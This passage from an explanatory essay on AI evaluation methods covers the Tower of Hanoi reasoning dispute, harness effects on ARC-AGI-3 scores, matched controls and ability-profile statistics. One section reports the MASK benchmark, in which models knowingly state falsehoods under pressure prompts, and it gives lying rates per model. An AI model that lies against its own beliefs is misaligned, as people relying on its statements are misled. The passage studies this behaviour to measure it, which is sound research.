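For the third, Lawsen changed the answer format by asking several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Listing the 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens, but the models produced the program in under 5,000, with what he calls very high accuracy. He did not have the budget for many trials and describes the experiment as preliminary.

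The River Crossing objection was right. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs and dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The output limit does not explain the remaining failures. Eight disks need 255 moves, which Lawsen estimates would take roughly 2,550 tokens. He acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40, and cutting an answer short would not cause an illegal move.

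The effect of asking for a program is harder to assess. The model no longer has to carry out thousands of moves, which Lawsen considers separate from reasoning. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that solutions to such puzzles probably appear in the models' training data. A model could reproduce the program from memory, so the new format may have removed the auxiliary demand but introduced a shortcut.

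### What the replications supplied

Later experiments removed the suspected demands one by one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reduced answer length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, with trouble from four disks onwards. They mostly made legal moves but cycled without making progress. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact number of disks at which trouble began is uncertain.

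The results were very different for River Crossing, which had looked like the worst case. Given only solvable puzzles, the model solved them with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work, so the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty. These results come from a different model and do not refute everything in the original study. Shojaee and colleagues had seen failures with as few as three pairs, and they argue that a boat that holds four makes the puzzle less suitable as a test of planning.

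The models might also have failed because they had to remember where the disks were. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques et al., 2025) removed this need for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 by using software that showed them the new position after every move and blocked illegal moves. Their performance collapsed earlier than before, and they often got stuck in loops.

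The change affected more than memory, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that memory was not the problem. In the original format, a model could recite a solution it had seen in training. Playing move by move makes that harder, as Su and colleagues note, and also requires a separate tool call for each move. They ran each condition once and did not give the interactive version to the reasoning models. Their result shows that the interactive version was not enough to make these two models succeed, but it does not show how much having to remember the position had hurt their performance.

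Shojaee and colleagues also tried supplying the plan. They put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. When critics suggested that the models already knew this method, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with the less familiar Checker Jumping and got a similar result. They saw this as a further weakness in reasoning. But if supplying the plan made little difference, finding it probably wasn't what held the models back. The remaining possible cause is execution, which Sinha and colleagues tested with their running totals.

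In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) examined execution more closely by giving three models an explicit rule for choosing each move in a ten-disk puzzle and asking for the first c moves. They numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

They explain this by small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of earlier text. The errors add up until a wrong token wins. With some further assumptions, the chance of a completely correct answer is

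accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a rate of noise, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. If q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r at 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. If the chance of an error at each move were constant, a model with 98% accuracy over 50 moves would still have about 93% over 200. A sudden collapse can therefore come from noise that builds up steadily, without any change in how the model reasons.

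The formula fitted most results across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but fitted once the prompt forced the model to use one fixed method. A good fit weakens any argument that relies on the shape of the curve, though it doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) make such an argument in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and again report sharp drops, often of more than 50%. They reason that performance should decline gradually if a model has a real method and abruptly if it relies on patterns. But they also note that small errors compound over the 2ⁿ − 1 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, which alone produces a sharp collapse. At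 99.5% accuracy per move, the success rate would fall from 73% with six disks to 28% with eight and under 1% with ten.

Much of the dispute is about what "reasoning" includes. Shojaee and colleagues count executing logical steps as part of it, and Utsho and colleagues define it as producing a valid sequence of moves. By those definitions, the failures are failures of reasoning, and supplying the execution would invalidate the test. Lawsen wants to measure whether a model understands the solution, which makes execution an auxiliary demand. The experiments can separate understanding from execution, but they can't establish which one a test of reasoning should measure. A tester who doesn't want to choose can report both. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the strategy and has the model write down each move and the resulting position, which separates errors in choosing a move from errors in tracking the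 puzzle.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A similar question arose in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize organisation. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. Models receive each frame as text, so they don't need vision.

In July 2026, OpenAI complained about the test's *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

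OpenAI built its own harness, which kept the reasoning and replaced the lost history with a summary, a feature called *compaction*. On the public games, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later ran its own comparison. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, gives results for OpenAI's next model on games that are not fully public. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does.

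| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two most quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best from each harness and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the harness alone made a difference of 35.9 points. Even with effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best Standard score. Extra effort may have helped on the Standard harness largely because the model had to work out the game again at every turn, as OpenAI had seen GPT-5.6 Sol do when the harness discarded its reasoning.

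Astra's score of 62.7% is the right one for comparing it with other models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the same Standard harness, so the improvement between the two models was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many reports instead compare 7.8% with 99.9%, which combines the effects of a better model and a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did this.

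The Provider Adapter better measures how well Astra can play when it keeps its train of thought. It is also closer to how people use the model, since OpenAI enables the same two features in its own products. But nearly every score with it is at the ceiling, so these games can no longer show which of two settings, or of two excellent models, is better.

Which score isolates the target ability again depends on how that ability is defined. ARC Prize says the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. It doesn't list memory, and the human players could remember what they had just been thinking. Both points favour the Provider Adapter score. But ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it decides to keep. If choosing what to write down is part of the target ability, the Standard score is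 the right one.

The Standard harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may not handicap them all equally. A model whose training relied on keeping its reasoning may lose more when the harness discards it than a model that never had this feature. With the Provider Adapter, by contrast, a comparison between companies would include the quality of their memory features.

The retained reasoning and the compaction changed together in both comparisons, so neither comparison shows which mattered more. A third run with only one of the two features would help answer that.

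### When help does part of the work

The main objection to supplying an ability is that the help may also perform part of the target ability or create a shortcut. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a deduction game in which some players received a table of the remaining possibilities. It reports fewer incorrect deductions overall with the table, although one of its two models, GPT-4o-mini, made them at about the same rate either way. Such a table would undermine a test of long-term memory because it stores information the player should have to remember. It is acceptable in a test of deduction as long as it only records what the player has worked out, and doesn't do the deduction itself by crossing out impossible cases.

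In the same experiment, when only a minority of players had the table, the group's accusations became nearly as accurate as when everyone had it. In games with several players, helping one agent can therefore change the results of agents that received no help.

The objection applies more strongly to code tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, fight and predict patrols. Writing those programs took ability, but the programs then did some of the planning. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

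One way to check whether help does too much is to work out how far the score should rise. If a system reads the contract correctly 90% of the time, misreading can have caused it to lose at most 10% of its games, whether or not reading and negotiating are independent. If a summary of the contract raises its score by 25 points, the summary must also be helping in some other way, perhaps by pointing out which clauses to bargain over. A rise above the limit is a reason to inspect the help, but it doesn't prove that the help is unfair, because a long contract can leave a system less capacity for negotiating even when it reads every word correctly.

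The tester can also give the help to subjects that don't need it. In the study of simplified mathematics items, the new wording made almost no difference to proficient readers, which suggests that it didn't change the mathematics. If their marks had risen as much as the language learners' did, the simpler items would probably have been easier in some other way. Similarly, a summary of the contract should barely help a system that already reads contracts perfectly.

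A third check is to give the help to a player without the target ability, such as a program that makes random legal offers. If the program starts winning negotiations, the help has created a shortcut.

Finally, the tester can replace the help with an imitation that looks the same but contains nothing useful, such as a notepad with entries from a different game. If the score rises just as much, the gain did not come from the information in the notepad, and may have come from the extra turns or thinking time. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) studies models that can call tools to inspect an image while they reason, and uses interventions to separate gains from the evidence a tool returns from gains that come merely from calling it. Across six models and five benchmarks, a minority of well-calibrated cases accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. In many other cases, the model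 called the tool but did not use what it returned.

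## Measuring the other abilities separately and allowing for them

Sometimes a tester can't remove a task's demands on other abilities. For example, a test of how well agents negotiate over long contracts has to use long contracts. The tester can instead leave the task as it is, measure the other abilities with separate tasks, and use those results to interpret the score. This keeps the task realistic, but the interpretation depends on assumptions about how the abilities combine.

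### Choosing a matched control

As a matched control for the negotiation game, the tester could give a system the same contract, opponent messages and reply format, but ask it to report what the contract says about each offer. A system that reads badly will do badly on both tasks, while one that only negotiates badly will do well on the control. A test of cooperation can similarly compare coding agents that work alone with agents that work in pairs.

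The two tasks should differ only in how much they require the target ability, but this is hard to arrange. Khng and Lee (2014), in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, gave pupils in Singapore a test of *inhibition*, the ability to suppress an automatic response. The pupils pressed a key to show how many symbols were on the screen. If it showed "222", the right answer was 3, and they had to resist pressing 2.

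Khng and Lee used two controls, neither of which removes only the need for inhibition. In one, the symbols were asterisks, so there was no digit to ignore. In the other, the digit matched how many digits were shown, as in "4444". The matching digits look more like the full task, but they also indicate the right answer, which helps some people more than others. Asterisks avoid that problem but remove the digit altogether.

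### Differences and ratios

The obvious way to use a control is to subtract the full score from the control score and treat the drop as a measure of weakness in the target ability. If abilities multiply, this goes wrong. If the control measures reading perfectly, System A, the better negotiator, and System B, the better reader, get these results:

| | Control | Full game | Drop | Full game / control |
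|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

B fails at negotiation four times as often as A (0.4 against 0.1), but its drop is seven times as large. In the product model, the drop is b − ab, or b(1 − a), so a system that reads badly can only have a small drop. The drop can even rank systems wrongly. A third system with 0.1 on reading and 0.6 on negotiation would fall from 0.10 to 0.06, the smallest drop of the three, although it negotiates no better than B.

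The ratio avoids this because ab / b = a. It gives 0.9 for A and 0.6 for the other two, which are their true negotiating abilities.

Subtraction works when the abilities contribute separate amounts to a total. If a system spends 40 minutes reading and 20 minutes negotiating, subtracting the reading time from the total leaves the 20 minutes of negotiating, however fast the system reads. The tester therefore needs to know how the abilities combine before choosing a calculation.

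Division can also help when neither of two tasks isolates an ability. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) describes the psychologist Larry Jacoby's method for separating conscious from unconscious memory. People study a list of words and then complete word fragments. In one task they may use any word, including those on the list, and in the other they must avoid words on the list.

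Let c be the chance that conscious memory retrieves a listed word, and u the chance that unconscious memory does. In the task that allows listed words, people fail to produce one only if both kinds of memory fail, with probability (1 − u)(1 − c). In the task that forbids them, people produce a listed word if unconscious memory supplies it and conscious memory fails to recognise it, with probability u(1 − c). Dividing the first probability by the second eliminates c and leaves (1 − u) / u. If the two probabilities are 35% and 15%, the ratio is 2.33 and u is 0.3. They add up to 1 − c, so c is 0.5. The method assumes that the two kinds of memory succeed or fail independently, an assumption other psychologists have disputed.

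Guessing on the control can also distort the ratios. If the control is a quiz with four options per question, guessing raises A's control score from 0.50 to 0.625 and lowers its ratio from 0.9 to 0.72. B's ratio falls only from 0.6 to 0.58, because B seldom needs to guess. The tester has to correct the control score for guessing before dividing by it.

Ratios are also very imprecise when the control score is low. With 100 attempts at each task, the 95% confidence interval for A's ratio runs from about 0.67 to 1.21. For the system that scored 0.10 and 0.06, it runs from about 0.23 to 1.59, so we learn almost nothing about how well that system negotiates. Sternberg cautions that an average of ratios generally differs from a ratio of averages, so it is safer to divide the overall scores than to calculate a ratio for each small batch of games and average those.

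### When adding one demand changes the others

Both calculations assume that adding the target demand leaves the other processes unchanged. In the negotiation game, they assume a system reads the contract equally well whether it only has to report the terms or also has to plan its next offer.

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders relied on this assumption in 1868, when he tried to time the steps of thought. He measured how quickly people responded to a signal when only one response was possible and when they had to choose between responses. He then subtracted the shorter time from the longer one to estimate how long the extra mental steps took. Psychologists call his assumption *pure insertion*, because it holds that the extra steps can be inserted without affecting the rest.

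Later experiments showed that adding a step to a task can change the other steps. For example, someone who knows which key to press may prepare the movement before the signal appears, but can't do so when there is a choice of keys. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* raises the same objection to modern tests of inhibition. If inhibition interacts with the general demands of the task, the difference between two conditions includes the effect of that interaction as well as inhibition.

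Sternberg had proposed a way around this in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). The experimenter keeps every step in the task and makes individual steps harder. If two changes affect different steps that happen one after the other, the delays the changes cause should add up.

His later article describes an experiment in which people identified a clear or degraded digit and responded with one keystroke or three. Electrical recordings from the scalp divided the average reaction time of 416 milliseconds into 264 before the brain started to prepare the hand movement and 152 afterwards. The quality of the digit and the number of keystrokes affected separate parts of the reaction time, which supports treating identification and response as separate steps.

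A tester can check the product model in a similar way, by combining a matched control with a version of the task that removes the auxiliary demand. System A scores 0.5 on the reading control and 0.9 at negotiation when it gets a perfect summary of the contract. If reading and negotiating don't interfere, it should score 0.45 on the full game. If it scored only 0.30, the ratio of full score to control would be 0.6, and A would look no better than B at negotiating, even though its real problem was doing both tasks at once.

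Sternberg describes a corresponding check for reaction times. It takes four tasks: one with neither of two extra steps, two with one step each, and one with both. Adding one step should cause the same delay whether or not the other is present. Three tasks, each with one more step than the last, can't test this, because the two increases always add up to the total increase.

He also warns against concluding that a process hasn't changed just because an experiment found no significant change. An imprecise experiment will often miss a real change. If A wins 45 of 100 full games, its true success rate could be from about 35% to 55%, so moderate interference could easily go unnoticed.

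### The reliability of a difference

Even when subtraction is the right calculation, the difference may be too imprecise to rank subjects. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between subjects and not from random error. For two tests with equal variance, the reliability of the difference between them is

(mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

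Suppose two tests each have a high reliability of 0.9 and their scores correlate 0.8. The difference between the scores then has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5, which means half of its variance is noise.

To see why, suppose each test has a variance of 100, of which 90 is real and 10 is error. If the tests have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the two scores has a variance of 100 + 100 − (2 × 80), or 40. Most of the real variance cancels because subjects who do well on one test tend to do well on the other. The errors are independent and don't cancel, so they contribute 10 + 10 = 20 of the remaining 40.

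A control task that closely matches the full task should correlate strongly with it, since the two share most of their demands, but a strong correlation makes the difference between their scores less reliable. *The reliability paradox* explains that experimenters often subtract a baseline to remove differences between people, which makes an average effect easier to show. The subtraction also leaves little real variation with which to rank individuals.

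Some difference scores are reliable enough. In two of the tests in *The reliability paradox*, people made hardly any mistakes on the control, so the difference in errors mostly reflected their mistakes on the full task. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* points out that difference scores can work well if both measures are reliable and the real differences in change are large.

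Testers can often ask AI systems many more questions than people could answer before getting tired or bored. Asking five times as many on each test would reduce the error variance in the example from 10 to 2. The difference would then have a variance of 24, of which 20 is real, giving a reliability of 0.83. But more questions won't correct a wrong calculation. If abilities multiply, even a very reliably measured drop still depends on how well the system reads. Ratios can also be unreliable, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference between two logarithms.

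### True-belief controls for theory of mind

Some controls are meant to expose a shortcut. *Theory of mind* is the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it with a *false-belief task*. A child sees someone put an object in one place, then sees it moved while that person is away. A child who understands that the person missed the move will expect them to look in the original place.

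*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Ullman (2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, with variations on false-belief tasks. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about its contents. Ullman then kept the story much the same but made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn and their belief was now true. GPT-3.5 often passed the original task, but its answers to the new version didn't reflect the changed belief.

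Simple strategies would produce different results on the two versions:

| Strategy | Ordinary bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what the person can see | Right | Right |
| Always answer with the label | Right | Wrong |
| Always answer with the real contents | Wrong | Right |

A test with only ordinary bags would give full marks to a model that always repeats the label. Averaging over both versions would give that model 50%, the same as one that always names the contents. Giving credit only when a model gets both versions right would score both strategies at zero. The control showed that GPT-3.5 could have passed the original tasks without working out what the person believed.

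The transparent bag is an imperfect control. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that a model trained only on language has never seen one. GPT-3.5 might have failed because it didn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside, which is a different weakness from being unable to reason about beliefs. Asking directly whether the person can see the popcorn would help distinguish the two. If the model gets that question wrong, its answer about the belief is poor evidence of whether it can reason about beliefs.

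Kosinski (2024) had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. A model could still apply a habit to new stories, which a true-belief control can detect. Kosinski's and Ullman's results both concern models that are now several generations old, and Ullman's are examples rather than an estimate of how often models fail.

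### Measuring belief before honesty

The question about the transparent bag checks a prerequisite. A tester can do the same across a whole benchmark, measuring the prerequisite for every item and using the result to interpret the answer. Tests of honesty need this step, because a model that says something false may be lying or may be mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so models seem more honest as they learn more facts.

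They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and that the model makes to convince someone that it is true. Their benchmark has 1,500 scenarios, each about a fact that a tester can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further questions if the answer is yes or no.
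2. Another language model extracts the answer from each response. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief about that fact.
3. A program compares the answer under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 86.4% of them.

Across 27 models, the rank correlation between training computation and accuracy was 0.87, while the correlation between training computation and honesty was −0.60. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and a test that mixed accuracy with honesty could have hidden this.

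The benchmark's honesty score is the share of scenarios in which the model didn't lie, including those where it avoided the question or had no belief. The last column below leaves these out and gives lies as a share of the cases where the model was clearly either honest or lying.

| Model | Accurate | Honest | Lied | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 36% |
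| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in half as many scenarios as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was clearly honest or dishonest in only 27% of the scenarios, and in those cases it lied more often than Claude. The last column is also an imperfect measure of honesty, because refusing to answer is a legitimate way to avoid lying.

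Ren and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the cases where a model had no belief. The negative correlation between computation and honesty weakened but did not disappear. When they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, there was no correlation. The claim that larger models are no more honest therefore has better support than the claim that they are less honest.

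If the tester leaves out cases where a model has no belief, each model is judged on a different set of facts. A small model may have stable beliefs only about very well-known facts, while a large one is also tested on obscure ones. The tester could limit the comparison to facts about which both models have a belief, but would lose many scenarios. Khng and Lee had a similar problem when they excluded pupils who got less than 66% on easy trials, which removed nobody from the top academic stream but 69% of the lowest. They suspected boredom more than inability, but either way the remaining pupils were no longer a representative sample.

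MASK also requires a version of pure insertion, since the pressure must change the model's incentives without changing its belief. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided prompts that claim new evidence, which could reasonably change a model's belief. As a further check, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly been honest or dishonest.

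The lying rates don't estimate how often these models lie in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke lies and kept only those in which an AI had responded dishonestly.

### Predicting a score from its parts

A task with several prerequisites needs more than one check. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, the study with the block towers, compares predicted and actual results to measure how fully a model applies its abilities to a given goal. The target is the model's tendency to use its abilities, so the abilities themselves are auxiliary demands.

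The score is

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

where "random" is the result of acting at random and "predicted" is the result of using the relevant abilities fully. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did the task badly. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated its abilities.

In the two-block task with noisy measurements, each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. If a model's measuring ability predicts an average of 17 centimetres and its towers average 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the predicted 2 centimetres over random choice, and its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

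To find the predicted height, the researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors. For each set of blocks, the simulation added a randomly chosen error to each true height, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded their true combined height. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times for each setting.

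A harder task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The model had to think of possible arrangements, work out their heights and choose the best, so the researchers tested each of these abilities separately. In another version, the model also had to build the towers while some of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text interrupted it. A final version combined all of this with the noisy measurements.

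The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of their predicted results, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results were consistent with full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers.

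Performance and goal-directedness could differ considerably. No model did the interrupted building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the performance predicted from their abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement as a separate task but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

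A shortfall could also come from length, because the full task produces a longer text and models often get worse as a text grows. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, so length alone can't explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

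Poor planning is another possible cause. From the records, the researchers judged that the models nearly always understood how to approach the task, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse. Encouragement would not normally make up for a missing ability, so this supports the researchers' interpretation. But even with encouragement, the model did far worse than predicted.

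The method still counts anything the separate tests fail to measure as part of goal-directedness. Keeping track of several half-finished subtasks, for example, is arguably an ability in its own right, and none of the separate tests requires it. The calculation also assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model is equally careless on both, the researchers will underestimate its abilities, and it can get a perfect score for goal-directedness.

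## Estimating several abilities from tasks that mix them

A good matched control is hard to find, but testers can manage without one if they have many tasks that mix the same abilities in different amounts. They rate how much of each ability every task requires, then use a statistical model to find the ability levels that best explain which tasks a system passed and failed.

Suppose a system loses a negotiation game with a long contract and a tough opponent. It may have misread the contract or bargained badly. If it beats tough opponents when the contract is short, reading is the more likely weakness. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* presents a way to automate this kind of reasoning.

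### Two ways to combine abilities

The statistics come from educational testing, where *item response theory* relates the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Both are on the same scale. The model subtracts the difficulty d from the ability a, and the logistic function s turns the difference into a probability:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is s(0), or 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% if it is one unit lower. The formula c + (1 − c) × s(a − d) allows for guessing, where c is the chance of guessing correctly. For a question with four options, c is 25%, so the chance of success never falls below 25%.

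When a task makes two demands, d1 and d2, on two abilities, a1 and a2, the tester has to decide how they combine. There are two basic forms:

s(a1 − d1) × s(a2 − d2)

s(a1 + a2 − d1 − d2)

The first form is the product model again, with a formula for each of the two chances, so a strength in one ability can't offset a weakness in the other. In the sum form, a surplus of one ability makes up for a shortage of the other. Here are the predictions for a task whose demands are both 1:

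| Abilities | Product form | Sum form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

The last row suggests how to choose between the two forms. If systems that are excellent at reading still lose most games against tough opponents, the product form fits better. The sum form fits better when one ability can substitute for another, as when a system can either remember earlier offers or work them out again from the record.

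Choosing the wrong form distorts the profile. Suppose the product form is correct, and the tester already knows the first ability of the system with abilities 2 and 0. If the tester used the sum form to explain the system's 20% success rate, they would estimate its second ability at about −1.4 instead of 0.

Ordinary item response models estimate the difficulty of each question from everyone's results on the test. This works well for people, because one year's pupils are much like the next year's. But AI systems change quickly, and adding new systems can change the estimates for all the old ones. If the difficulties come from labels instead, a tester can estimate a profile from a single system's results.

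### Measurement layouts

A *measurement layout* is a network of formulas that connects a task's demands and a system's abilities to its chance of success. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* builds one for the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents had to find and reach a reward in a three-dimensional arena. The layout covers 69 simple tasks and 68 competing agents, whose design the researchers knew nothing about. It takes five steps:

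1. The researchers label the demands of each task. Here, these are the reward's size, its distance, whether it is to the left or right, and whether it is behind the agent.
2. They list what might affect an agent's results. They chose two abilities, navigation and vision, along with a possible preference for turning left or right and a level of random noise.
3. They write the *linking functions*, the formulas that connect the labels to the results. For navigation, the formula subtracts the effects of distance and of a reward behind the agent from the agent's ability, adds the effect of any left or right preference, and applies a logistic function. For vision, it does the same with the agent's visual ability and the smallness of the reward. The layout then multiplies the two results, since an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from being able to walk to it, and allows for noise.
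4. A program infers the profile. It starts with a wide range of possible abilities and gives more weight to those that make the agent's actual successes and failures likely. The output is an estimate of each ability with a margin of error.
5. To predict the result of a new task, the program puts its labels and the estimated profile through the same formulas.

For example, suppose a negotiating system is equally likely to be a good reader, with ability 2 in reading and 0 in bargaining, or a good bargainer, with the reverse. It wins a game with a long contract and an easy opponent, where the reading demand is 1 and the bargaining demand is −3. (The scale has no natural zero, so −3 means a very light demand.) In the product form, a good reader wins this game 70% of the time and a good bargainer 27% of the time, so the chance that the system is the good reader rises from 50% to 72%. If it then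 loses a game with a short contract and a tough opponent, that chance rises to 86%.

In the competition, agents that were good at navigation tended to have good vision too, but some agents in the middle of the range had quite uneven abilities. The estimates for the best and worst agents reached the ends of the scale. An agent that passes every task is at least good enough for the smallest and most distant rewards in the test, but the results can't show how much better it is.

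A profile's main advantage over an average score is that it depends much less on the mix of tasks. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that succeeds in half of 100 navigation trials. If the tester adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and the agent passes them all, its score rises to about 95%, although it navigates no better. They also found two agents in the same competition with similar success rates. One did well when rewards were large and close, while the other succeeded and failed with no clear pattern. The first would be much easier to use safely, because its owner would know when to expect a failure.

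A layout depends heavily on what its designers know about the task. If they leave out an ability that the tasks require, such as memory, its effect shows up as noise or contaminates the estimates of the other abilities, as it would a raw score. The main safeguard is to test the layout's predictions on tasks that the program didn't use to infer the profile.

A tester who only wants predictions can train an *assessor*, a separate model that predicts from a task's features whether a system will succeed. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares assessors with layouts on Melting Pot, a contest in cooperation between agents. An assessor can predict success at low and high levels of a demand but failure in between, which makes little sense as a description of an ability. Simpler assessors give each demand a weight, but the weights change with the mix of tasks. A layout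 avoids both problems because its formulas are set in advance so that more ability raises the chance of success and more demand lowers it.

### Demands that rise together

The tester could not have learned which of the two profiles was right from a game with a long contract and a tough opponent, because a player with either profile would win such a game 20% of the time. A whole test has the same fault if the two demands are equal in every game. The chance of success is then s(a1 − d) × s(a2 − d), which stays the same when the two abilities swap values.

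| Reading demand, bargaining demand | Good reader (2 and 0) | Good bargainer (0 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 and −3 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| −3 and 1 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

A quantity is not *identifiable* when different values of it predict exactly the same data. With enough games from the first three rows, a tester could discover that the system has one strong ability and one weak one, because a system with abilities 1 and 1 would instead win 53%, 25% and 7% of them. But the tester couldn't tell which ability was the strong one, even from a million such games. Far fewer games would be enough if one demand were heavy and the other light, as in the last two rows, so the tester should add games of that kind.

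The sum form has a more serious problem. The abilities appear in it only as a1 + a2, so a system with abilities 2 and 0 gets the same prediction as one with 1 and 1 on every task, whatever the demands. To separate them, the tester needs tasks that use the abilities in different proportions, and a model that gives each ability a weight for each task:

s(w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 − d)

A task with weights of 1 and 0 on two abilities measures only the first. A perfect matched control is such a task, with the weight of 0 on the target ability.

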